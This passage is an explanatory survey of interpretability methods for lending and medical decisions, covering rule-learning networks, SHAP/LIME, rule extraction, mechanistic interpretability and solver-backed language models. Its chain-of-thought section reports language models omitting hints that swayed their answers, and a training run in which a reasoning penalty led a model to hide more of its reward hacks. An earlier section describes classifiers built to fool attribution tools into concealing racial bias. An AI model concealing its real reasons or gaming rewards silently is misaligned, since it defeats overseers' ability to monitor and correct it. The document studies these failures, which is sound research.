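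Suppose the winning candidate has a weight of 0.6 and its condition is true to degree 0.7. If AND means multiplication, the result is 0.42, which rounds to false. But if the program rounds the two numbers first, it gets 1 × 1, which is true. The bank's printed rule would then refuse an applicant whom the network had approved. Bizzaro and Daniele use Gödel logic, in which AND takes the smaller number and OR takes the larger. The result is then 0.6, and the program gets true whether it rounds before or after combining the numbers. This always works because AND and OR each return one of the numbers they were given, so no step can create a value on the wrong side of 0.5. But training easily gets stuck, so the researchers add random noise to the weights.

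Bizzaro and Daniele also tested two older rule-learning networks, which makes it possible to compare the rounding gap across designs:

| Network | Task | F1 before rounding | F1 after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Logic Networks | Average of five tables | 0.946 | 0.949 |
| Logic of Hypotheses | Average of twelve tables | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Multi-Layer Logical Perceptron | Average of twelve tables | 0.87 | 0.84 |
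| Differentiable Logic Networks | Tic-tac-toe from images | 0.96 | 0.37 |

Individual results differ widely from the average. Rounding cut the perceptron's score from 0.83 to 0.74 on a chess dataset but raised it from 0.69 to 0.75 on a bank's marketing data. The clearest failure is in the last row, where the network judged from images whether X had won a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers then ran its rounded rules on boards given directly as symbols, which should have been easier, but the score collapsed. A model that always gives the more common answer scores about 0.39, so the rules were worthless even though the network was excellent.

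Lossless rounding guarantees only that the rules match the network, which may itself perform poorly. On the chess dataset, which has 18 possible outcomes, Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.69, lower than the perceptron's rules scored after rounding.

### When learned rules stop being readable

Tic-tac-toe shows how much two equally accurate sets of rules can differ. X wins by filling one of eight lines. Neural Logic Networks, trained only on finished boards and their results, found exactly these eight rules. A similar design, the Rule-based Representation Learner, also made no mistakes, but it used 314 rules on average. Its last layer adds up weighted votes from many tiny rules, so no single rule determines the result, and nobody can follow how hundreds of votes combine. Weighted votes are easier to follow when there are few of them. On the kidney data, Perreault and colleagues reduced this model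 to 13 weighted conditions, which a physician could use much like a scorecard.

Rules can also become too long. On census data about who has a high income, Neural Logic Networks produced 69 rules averaging more than 22 conditions each, or roughly 1,560 in total. Someone who meets one of these rules needs to read only that rule, but someone who meets none gets the default outcome, and the full explanation is that all 69 failed. A bank that learned rules for approving loans would have this problem with every applicant it refused. It would do better to learn rules for refusal, so that each refusal had at least one stated reason.

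The number of rules depends on the method as well as the data. On the bank marketing data, the older perceptron produced about 119 rules and Logic of Hypotheses about 14, with similar accuracy in the main comparison. On tic-tac-toe, the perceptron produced 8 rules and Logic of Hypotheses 12.

Training the same network twice can also give different rules. In one run, Perreault and colleagues' network found the three rows and three columns, but replaced each diagonal with the rule that X wins if there is no O on it. This rule is correct for every finished board in the data, but it would declare X the winner on an empty board. Both sets of rules are readable and have perfect scores, so a developer needs to know tic-tac-toe to see which set is safe to reuse.

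Finally, a rule is hard to understand if its terms have no meaningful names. In the image version of tic-tac-toe, each square contains a handwritten digit that stands for X, O or blank, and the network turns it into three unnamed outputs. A learned rule might then require "output 2" in three squares. Bizzaro and Daniele had to work out what each output stood for before they could read the rules. This is manageable with three symbols but would be much harder with a medical scan, where an output might not match anything a physician has a word for.

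### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's position is that there may be no need to explain an unreadable model if a readable one can do the job. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to "perpetuate bad practices" and could cause great harm, and that developers should design models that are interpretable from the start. In slides from 2021, Rudin defines a black box as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. By this definition, even a short scorecard is a black box if the company that owns it keeps it secret.

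The argument has two main parts. First, Rudin said in a 2020 talk that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and can mislead, as when the stand-in attributed a decision to an applicant's district although the model had used income. Interpretable models, by contrast, come with explanations that are faithful to what they compute. Second, developers do not seem to lose accuracy by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and may even gain it, because people who understand a model can find and fix its mistakes.

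The diabetes rule illustrates this kind of repair, as do the rules learned from the census data, some of which use a person's gender or country of origin to predict a high income. Perreault and colleagues warn that it would be unethical to turn such rules into a lending policy. An auditor who can read the rules can see the problem without a separate explanation method, but someone still has to check them, and readability does not remove the discrimination.

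The claim about accuracy is easy to overstate. In the 2019 journal version, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One accurate, readable model is enough to show that the trade-off isn't necessary. The claim in the talk is broader and has to be tested on each problem separately.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The main readable models for tables are rule lists, small decision trees and models that add up points. The most flexible of the last kind is the *generalized additive model*:

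score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that turns the value in one column into points, so a person can draw it and read off its effect. An applicant might start with 20 points of risk, gain 15 for a low income and 25 for high repayments, and lose 5 for a long time in the same job. The total is 55, and the bank refuses anyone above 50. The curve is a short table of points on a traditional scorecard and a straight line in linear and logistic regression. *Explainable boosting machines* learn the curves by adding many small corrections one after another. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) credits additive models with only "partial interpretability", and a model with 200 curves would be hard to understand.

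The usual opaque alternative to simple models is an ensemble of boosted trees, such as XGBoost. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that people can read each tree, but the prediction comes from the interaction of many trees. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that, on tabular data, boosted trees generally outperform deep networks, and additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. For many banks, the realistic choice is therefore between boosted trees and simple models, neither of which has a neural part.

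*XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets. On five of them, the better of two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within 0.05 of the best opaque model's F1 score. On two of those five, the gap was about 0.015. On the other two datasets, the simple models fell behind by 0.10 and 0.19. The choice of simple model also mattered. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36 and the decision tree 0.93, against 0.97 for XGBoost. A developer who tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that the problem needed an opaque model. The decision tree may still be too large for anyone to read, since a tree can reach high accuracy with thousands of branches.

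The paper classes its own model, a neural network, as fully interpretable. The model came within about 0.02 of the best opaque model on six datasets and within 0.07 on the seventh. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. This is a good result, but "fully interpretable" seems generous if a person cannot follow how the network computes those features.

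Perreault and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they count the rules. They compared their network with an optimal decision diagram, a non-neural relative of the decision tree in which branches can rejoin, and with XGBoost:

| Dataset | Neural Logic Networks: F1 (rules) | Decision diagram: F1 (rules) | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 (8) | 0.84 (30) | 1.00 |
| Chess endgame | 0.99 (9) | 0.98 (19) | 0.99 |
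| Kidney disease | 0.98 (7) | 0.98 (3) | 0.99 |
| Wine | 0.94 (29) | 0.96 (4) | 0.98 |
| Census income | 0.65 (69) | 0.60 (6) | 0.70 |

On the two games, where exact rules determine the answer, the neural rule learner was more accurate than the diagram and needed fewer rules. On the kidney and wine data, the diagram did about as well or better with far fewer rules. On the census data, both readable models were less accurate than XGBoost, and the neural rule learner's 69 long rules closed only half of the gap between the diagram and XGBoost.

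The type of readable model has to suit the problem. Another of the datasets describes a balance scale with a weight at some distance on each side, and the task is to predict which way it tips. Neural Logic Networks scored below 0.60, because a set of rules would have to list up to 625 cases. Yet a child can learn the answer, which is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare. An additive model can express this exactly, since the left side goes down when

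log(left weight) + log(left distance) − log(right weight) − log(right distance) > 0

The bank's 30% rule has the same form, because log(repayment) − log(income) is above log(0.3) exactly when the repayment is more than 30% of income. So a poor result for one readable model is weak evidence that no readable model would work.

The results for simple models are less favourable on Bizzaro and Daniele's twelve tabular datasets. Ordinary neural networks averaged 0.89, XGBoost 0.86, Logic of Hypotheses 0.85 and decision trees 0.82. Most of the decision trees' shortfall comes from a few datasets, and they scored within 0.02 of the best model on income, banknotes and mushrooms. Together, these comparisons support Rudin's narrower claim. Readable models often match opaque ones on tabular data or come close, but a developer cannot assume this without testing both.

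### Replies to Rudin

*No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models must themselves be explained. The tic-tac-toe tree, for example, needed explaining because it tested five squares when two were enough. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make its computations easier to understand. For instance, *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* limits each set of rules to fewer than ten steps so that clinicians can apply it in real time. This limit is useful and easy to check, but it does not ensure that every step in the explanation is necessary. A bank could address this objection by removing redundant conditions with the formal methods described earlier, which are much easier to run on a small tree than on a large network.

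*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models cannot adequately represent many interesting problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This objection is serious when the accuracy gap is large and persists on new patients. A gap of 0.015 on one dataset may matter less than the harm from a mistake nobody could see, such as the diabetes rule. The paper also concedes that flexible models can fit chance patterns in their training data, especially when there are many columns, so an opaque model's lead may shrink when a hospital starts using it.

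Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, which supports Rudin's position, says black boxes are popular partly because they require little effort. Some of the work of building readable models can be automated. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that sets of 5 to 30 rules taken from a boosted ensemble were consistently more accurate than readable tree-based models built directly from the data. This is compatible with Rudin's position if the small rule set is then used to make the decisions and the ensemble is discarded.

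Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, propose hybrids to resolve the dispute. They suggest that giving a network symbolic knowledge during training removes the need for explicit explanations, because designers can be confident that the network will follow that knowledge. This confidence is too optimistic when the rules act only as a penalty during training because, as Marra and colleagues noted, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rules on new inputs.

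### Inputs that do not have names yet

When the inputs are already named columns, a hybrid often has little advantage over a scorecard or a short list of rules. On the kidney data, for example, three rules from a decision diagram did almost as well as seven from a neural network. A neural rule learner may still be worth trying if a developer suspects that exact rules lie behind the data, as in tic-tac-toe, or wants to complete a partly known set of rules.

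Decision trees are less suited to images, text and signals. A tree can test whether a pixel is darker than some value, but not whether the top-left square of a tic-tac-toe board contains an X. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, trees cannot outperform neural networks when features are poorly defined and datasets are very large. In the image version of tic-tac-toe, the best version of Logic of Hypotheses learned to read the squares while also learning the rules of the game, using only the results. It scored 0.97, and its extracted rules scored 0.99 on boards given as symbols. In 4 of its 30 runs, it recovered the eight winning lines exactly.

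Many decisions involve both kinds of input. A hospital with a scan and a table of blood tests could use a network to turn the scan into a few labelled concepts, then combine these with the blood tests in a scorecard. In the payslip example, the network is useful only if the bank does not already have the applicant's income on record. If it does, the clerk can apply the 30% rule directly, with no risk of a misread payslip.

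## What can be explained about a purely neural network

When the input is a scan, a photograph or a letter, a short list of rules is often not an option, so the main alternative to a hybrid is an end-to-end network. Researchers can learn more from such a network than a risk score. They can score each part of the input by its influence on the output, extract rules that imitate the network, or study its internal activity. If the network is a language model, they can also read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

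### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

*Feature attribution* scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, run the network many times on altered inputs and measure how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's weights.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around that input. For a payslip, the program makes perhaps 1,000 copies of the scan and greys out different patches in each. It runs the network on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and looks for a linear model g that uses only a few patches and makes this sum as small as possible:

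Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², over all copies z

Here f(z) is the network's output for a copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If including the patch with the income figure typically adds 0.20 to the risk score and including the employer's logo adds 0.08, the bank learns that the logo has an influence it probably shouldn't have.

LIME is best at finding bad reasons behind good results. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a model made of 500 decision trees that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that, despite its accuracy, the model depended on a quirk of the dataset and would fail to tell such messages apart in the real world.

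### SHAP: a small calculation

SHAP uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the network's output for this applicant and its average output. For feature i out of n features:

score of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], over all sets S that leave out i

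In this formula, v(S) is the network's average output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

Suppose the network uses three features and its average risk score is 0.30. For an applicant with a low income, a high repayment and an unpaid court debt, these are the average scores as the features become known:

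| Known features | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.40 |
| Repayment | 0.45 |
| Court debt | 0.50 |
| Income and repayment | 0.61 |
| Income and court debt | 0.60 |
| Repayment and court debt | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.81 |

The court debt adds 0.20 no matter when it becomes known. Income adds 0.10 if the repayment is unknown but 0.16 if it is known, because a low income is worse when the repayment is high. Each situation occurs in three of the six possible orders, so income scores the average, 0.13. Likewise, the repayment adds 0.15 or 0.21 and scores 0.18. The three scores add up to 0.51, exactly the gap between 0.30 and 0.81. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up to the gap.

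With 30 features there are more than a billion possible sets, so SHAP usually has to work from a sample of them. A network can't run on an incomplete application, so SHAP also needs a way to represent unknown values. It usually fills them in with values from other applicants, known as the background sample.

### Why two runs can give different reasons

Because the sampling is random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), researchers ran SHAP five times on cases from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, using a neural network designed for tables. The most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same case. A better way of choosing the background sample reduced this to 32.0%. Small changes in the scores can reverse the order of two features that are close, such as those scoring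 0.20 and 0.18 in the example above, so the bank could give the court debt as the main reason after one run and the repayment after another.

LIME has the same weakness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces some of LIME's uncertainty to how it samples inputs around the original. How a bank records its data can also affect explanations. In an experiment reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted one numerical feature into bands, as a bank might do with income. In the worst condition, 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores but kept the same predicted class. However, the three most important features stayed the same, so the ranking was much more reliable here than on the borrowers' data. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than the bands did.

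Different methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between supposedly interchangeable methods was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a network ignores the applicant's district, but people in that district tend to have low incomes. If SHAP fills in unknown features from all applicants, the district scores 0. If it uses only applicants who share the known features, the district gets a positive score, because learning the district makes a low income more likely. Both calculations are correct, but only the first matches what most people mean by "the network used the district".

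The paper therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and treat unknown features the same way before drawing conclusions from a disagreement between them. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive properties. Better software can make the scores more stable, but it cannot produce one set of scores that is right for every purpose.

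### Models built to fool the tools

Filling in features from random applicants creates people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that make biased decisions on real inputs but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that the tools create. Because LIME and SHAP test the classifier mostly on artificial inputs, they report the harmless feature.

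The trick worked on several real datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records about criminal defendants. Slack and colleagues deliberately built classifiers that discriminated by race, yet the explanations looked innocuous. An auditor could still find the bias by comparing decisions about real people, because the trick did not change those decisions. Relying on attribution scores alone is therefore risky when the company that supplies the model has something to hide.

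### Rules that imitate a network

Attribution explains one output at a time. To get an overview, developers can run the network on a table of cases and train a set of readable rules to imitate its outputs.

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve sets of rules to imitate a neural network. They start with 100 random rule sets, keep those that agree most often with the network, and combine and alter them to produce new ones. After 200 generations, the best rule sets agree with the network fairly well but can be very long. On a breast cancer dataset, they contained an average of about 39 conditions. Adding a second goal, to use as few conditions as possible, cut the average to 1.5. The average also fell from 132 to 7 for heart disease and from 103 to about 6 for diabetes.

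These rules are readable, but the reported results measure how often they give the correct diagnosis, not how often they match the network (their fidelity). We can still work out some of the fidelity from these results. In one experiment, the researchers trained the network on breast cancer cases with typical measurements. On new cases of this kind, the network was always right and the short rules were right 94.7% of the time, so their fidelity was the same. On cases with extreme measurements, the rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network only 75.9%. The two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those cases, so fidelity was at most 83.4%.

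Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that black-box systems can be made explainable, but their results are better evidence for replacing the network. When the rules give a correct diagnosis and the network gives a wrong one, the rules can't explain the network's mistake. A hospital could use the rules instead, as Rudin would advise.

The researchers also tried to extract rules without the original data, by running the network on random inputs. This method would be useful to an auditor who has access to a model but not to its training data. The resulting rules were less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the rules having reproduced the network's errors in regions where it had little training data. Reproducing those errors made the rules worse at diagnosis but may have made them a better description of the network.

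State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, measure fidelity directly. Their tool trains a small decision tree to imitate an opaque model, then uses a solver to answer questions about the tree. A user can ask what would have to differ for the output to change, and require that race and sex stay the same and that age does not go down. The tree can imitate the model as a whole, or the tool can train a new tree for each case, which only has to match the model on similar cases. With trees that ask at most three questions, the fidelity on five datasets about income and credit was:

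| Dataset | One tree for the whole model | A new tree for each case |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.921 | 0.946 |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 0.952 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 0.874 |
| Default Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 0.994 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 0.991 |

On the South German data, a single small tree gave the wrong output for almost one case in four. Larger trees match better but are harder to use. On the income data, allowing five questions instead of three raised fidelity from 0.921 to 0.948, but it also raised the average number of rules that led to a different outcome from about 4 to 14 per person.

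A tree can also have high fidelity without showing how to change the model's output. On the South German data, the trees for individual cases had a fidelity of 0.952, yet for 35% of the cases the tool found no change that would reverse the output. State and colleagues explain that the similar cases generated for the tree sometimes all had the same outcome. A tree built only from refusals can match the model perfectly on those cases by predicting refusal for everyone, but it doesn't show what an applicant could change to get a loan. The tool does let users check a suggested change against the original model.

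### Why matching outputs are not matching reasons

Even if the rules matched the network's every output, they might not give its reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that models often reach the same output in different ways. Across 20 datasets, the researchers took pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case and used SHAP to find each model's three most important features. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three features differed, and in 8.0% the models shared none of them.

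In some cases, a person's sex was among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, even though the two models made the same prediction. An auditor would suspect discrimination from the logistic regression explanation alone, but not from the XGBoost explanation alone. Each explanation was correct for its own model. An extracted rule set is also a different kind of model from the network it approximates, so it can easily leave out a feature the network uses or include one the network doesn't use.

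NeSyFOLD, which writes rules about the filters inside an image classifier, describes the computation more closely because the network does use those filters. But it treats each filter as on or off, while the network uses the exact strength of each filter's response. It also has to name the filters, and the name "bed" is misleading for a filter that responds to both beds and sofas. NeuroRule and ReasonX avoid the naming problem by working on tables, where the columns already have names, but as a result they can't explain how a network reads a payslip.

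### Looking inside the network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the procedure that a network's weights implement. Researchers break the network's activity into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it by changing that part. The result is a description of some internal *features* (patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable) and of *circuits* (the connections through which features affect each other and the output).

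*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes the induction head, a circuit that appears in many language models. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again later. One part of the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt" and directs the model to the word after it. Another part copies "Sally" to the current position, making it a likely next word. This explains how the model continues the text, and the explanation applies to any repeated phrase.

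The best test of such a hypothesis is *activation patching*. To find out where the bank's network represents income, a researcher could run it on a payslip of 2,500 euros and on a copy altered to show 2,800. Suppose the risk scores are 0.81 and 0.45. The researcher then runs the network on the first payslip again, but replaces the activity of a few chosen units with their activity from the second run. If the score falls to 0.48, those units account for most of the effect:

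(0.81 − 0.48) / (0.81 − 0.45) = 92%

This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activity, and it may find the income in a layer even if no later layer uses it.

Single units are often hard to interpret because, as explained earlier, networks pack many concepts into overlapping directions. Researchers therefore train a *transcoder*, a substitute for one of the network's layers that uses a much larger number of features but activates only a few at a time. If m(x) is the real layer's output for an input x, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is what that feature contributes, training minimises:

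‖m(x) − Σ aᵢvᵢ‖² + λ × Σ aᵢ

The first term trains the transcoder to match the layer, and the second trains it to use few features. A larger λ makes the result simpler but less accurate. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, one feature might stand for the person and another for sport, and together they might activate a feature for a discussion of basketball.

Replacing many layers with transcoders produces a *replacement model* whose steps people can try to follow. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built one for a small language model, and it predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, they added whatever the transcoders had missed as an error term and copied the original's attention patterns. This reproduces the original output exactly but leaves the error term and the attention patterns unexplained. The same group reported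 that on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

Both results are more than a year old, and newer transcoders may well do better. Still, a bank needs an explanation for every refusal, and a method that works on a quarter of cases would leave most refused applicants without one. It is also unclear how far a finding about one network applies to the next. Researchers hope that networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits, an idea called the universality hypothesis. If this is wrong, a bank that retrained its network every month would have to repeat the analysis each time.

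### Reasoning that a language model writes down

A bank could also give the payslip and its lending policy to a language model, which would write several paragraphs of reasoning and then a decision. This written reasoning is the easiest account to read, and it can cover things nobody has written a rule for, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. It is also part of the computation to some extent, because later words depend on earlier ones. When a problem has too many steps for a model to work out internally, it has to write down intermediate results and use them.

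But a model can write one reason and act on another. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. On new questions the models tended to choose A, and they wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changed the model's answer, it must have had an influence, so faithful reasoning should mention it:

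share mentioned = (answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it) / (all answers changed by the hint)

The share was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These models are old, and the hints took little thought to use, so the figures may not apply to long calculations. But many details in a loan application could act as hints, including the applicant's name.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative about what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related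 to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Together, these changes roughly quadrupled the number of silent shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the total then rose by 26%, about 46 of the 126 at the end were silent. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, shortcut-related words stayed about as common as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The original run was small and not part of any released model, but a bank that penalised its model for mentioning an applicant's district might get reasoning that never mentions the district and decisions that still depend on it. Google gives the episode as an example of why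 it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Cheng also reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test did not exist yet. A model with this ability could more easily leave something out of its written reasoning.

Researchers who depend on written reasoning therefore also look for other evidence. In a study of harmful behaviour described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers read what each model had written but treated it cautiously. They also looked at how the behaviour changed in similar runs and when they altered the situation. A bank could do the same by changing the applicant's name or district and running the model again.

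### What each account can answer about one refusal

When a hybrid misreads an income of 2,800 euros as 2,500, the applicant can spot the mistake in the trace. Attribution scores for the end-to-end network would probably highlight the income figure on the scan, but they would highlight it just as much if the network had read it correctly, so the applicant would learn that income mattered but not that the bank had misread it. A language model's reasoning might include the number 2,500. If the model had actually used that number, its reasoning would be as useful as the trace for finding this mistake.

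The trace can also show what did not affect a decision. Under the 30% rule, an applicant's district has no effect unless it changes how the network reads the income or the repayment. For an end-to-end network, an attribution score of 0 does not prove that the district has no effect. Neither do extracted rules or written reasoning that omit it. A formal proof could, but such proofs are so far feasible only for small networks.

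The hybrid has less of an advantage when the applicant asks whether a smaller loan would have been accepted, because the bank can rerun either system with the smaller amount. The written rule still lets the bank calculate the exact limit for any applicant, whereas with the network it has to search for the limit each time and may find that other details change it.

The trace can't show which marks on the scan produced the 2,500, but LIME or SHAP can estimate this. If a smudge or the employer's logo affected the reading, these attribution methods may reveal it, and activation patching can test whether the suspected cause is real. A trace also covers only one decision at a time, while extracted rules can give an auditor a rough picture of how a network treats thousands of applicants, including patterns nobody intended. If the refusal depended on a letter from the applicant, written reasoning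 may at least discuss the letter, which a fixed rule about income wouldn't take into account.

A hybrid's perception layer is itself a neural network, so developers can use the same methods on it. Asking why the network read a 5 rather than an 8 is narrower and easier to check than asking why the risk score is 0.81, because developers can compare the highlighted pixels with the digit on the payslip. They should apply the method to the perception layer alone, since Paul and colleagues got slow and scattered results when they ran SHAP on a whole hybrid. The methods still have the same weaknesses, and the highlighted pixels may differ from one run to the next.

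## Language models that hand the reasoning to a solver, rule engine or proof checker

A language model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer. Many developers therefore have the model write down facts or code, then leave the reasoning to a program that follows exact rules. This is probably the most common kind of hybrid in 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents a rule engine for decisions about eligibility, for example in immigration and insurance, and credits it with "full auditability". Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, describes combinations of language models and written decision models as "auditable, deterministic". Both descriptions fit the rule engine, but not the language model that supplies its facts.

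### From a letter to a decision

Suppose a bank lends only to people who have worked for their current employer for at least 12 months. An applicant applies on 1 December 2026 and sends a letter from her employer: "She joined us on 3 March 2024 and took up her present post on 1 September 2026." The system then works in four steps:

1. The language model reads the letter and writes a fact in the form the rules expect: `employed_since(applicant, "2026-09-01")`. This is a mistake, because she only changed posts on that date.
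2. The rule engine loads the bank's rule, which a person wrote earlier: an applicant is eligible if the time since that date is at least 12 months.
3. The engine counts three months and returns "not eligible".
4. The language model turns the result into a message: "We cannot offer you a loan because you have worked for your employer for only three months."

The log is complete. It contains the employer's letter, the fact, the rule, the calculation and the result, and the engine applied the rule correctly. But the answer is wrong because the applicant has worked there for almost 33 months.

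| Step | What a person can inspect | What happens on a second run |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the fact | The letter and the fact, but not how the model got from one to the other | The fact may change |
| The engine loads and applies the rule | Every condition and every calculation | The result is identical |
| The model reports the result | The engine's result and the message, but not how the model chose its words | The wording may change, and so may the stated reason |

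The first step, translating text into a program, can vary a good deal between runs. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), OpenAI's o3 model turned tax law and the facts of 100 cases into programs. It produced an answer in 90 cases, but two runs agreed on the answer in only 74.

### Pretrained models as readers

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* argues that hybrid systems should use a large pretrained model to turn inputs into symbols. Older hybrids often train their perception layer only on the final answers, which can lead it to learn reasoning shortcuts. A pretrained model that extracts symbols from a prompt isn't trained on the task's answers, so it isn't rewarded for taking these shortcuts.

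The researchers compared trained hybrids with prompted models on five tasks. The trained hybrids were more accurate on three, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and the prompted models on the other two, by 15 and 39 points. But when the researchers checked the cases that only the trained hybrid got right on three tasks, they found that it had used the correct symbols in 0%, 14% and 16% of them. In one task, the program identified plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. Most people who looked at the disputed pictures disagreed with the trained network about the edge and the shape, even though its readings led to the right plant.

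The prompted models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so the accuracy gap has probably narrowed. The argument is convincing about the meanings of symbols, since a model trained on millions of letters is unlikely to misinterpret "employed since", but the model can still pick the wrong date from a particular letter. The paper also does not settle how to choose the symbols and the program, which people still choose in most working systems.

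### How often the translation is wrong

Tax cases are useful for measuring translation errors because each has one correct amount. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues used tax rules that people had already written in Prolog, a logic programming language, so the model had to translate only the facts of each case. The system calculated the exact tax in 72% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Since the rules were correct and Prolog applied them exactly, the remaining errors presumably came from the translation. For example, a "son" fact in this format lists the child first and the parent second. If a model swapped them, Prolog would treat the parent as the child and could calculate the wrong tax without reporting an error.

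Leaving the calculation to Prolog still helped when the researchers changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 66% when it worked out the tax itself, but only from 83% to 77% when it translated the facts for Prolog.

Errors are more common when the model has to translate the rules as well. In Jurayj and colleagues' experiment, o3 got 75 of the 100 cases right and 15 wrong, and its program failed to give an answer in the other 10. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) collects especially hard cases, and no model tested got more than 44.4% of the tax amounts right. Many of the programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer.

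Newer models do much better, at least on tax forms, which set out the calculation line by line for ordinary taxpayers. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for both programs and computer-checked proofs. Each calculated line of a form became a small function. The researchers then tried two ways of repairing the program with the help of sample tax returns. In general debugging, the model sees the results and revises the program as it thinks best. In line-by-line repair, the system finds the lines with wrong values and has the model rewrite only those functions. These are the shares of new returns for 2025 that the programs got entirely right:

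| Model | One translation, no repair | General debugging | Line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |

Without writing a program, GPT-6 got only 66% of returns right, even with web search. Neither kind of repair is reliably better, and debugging can reduce accuracy. On returns for 2024, GPT-6 got 100% right with a single translation but 86.3% with general debugging.

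A wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong fact, because it affects everyone the rule covers. In the 2024 program, GPT-5.5 mistranslated the line that calculates the refund, so every return with a refund was wrong, and only 35.3% of returns were right after line-by-line repair.

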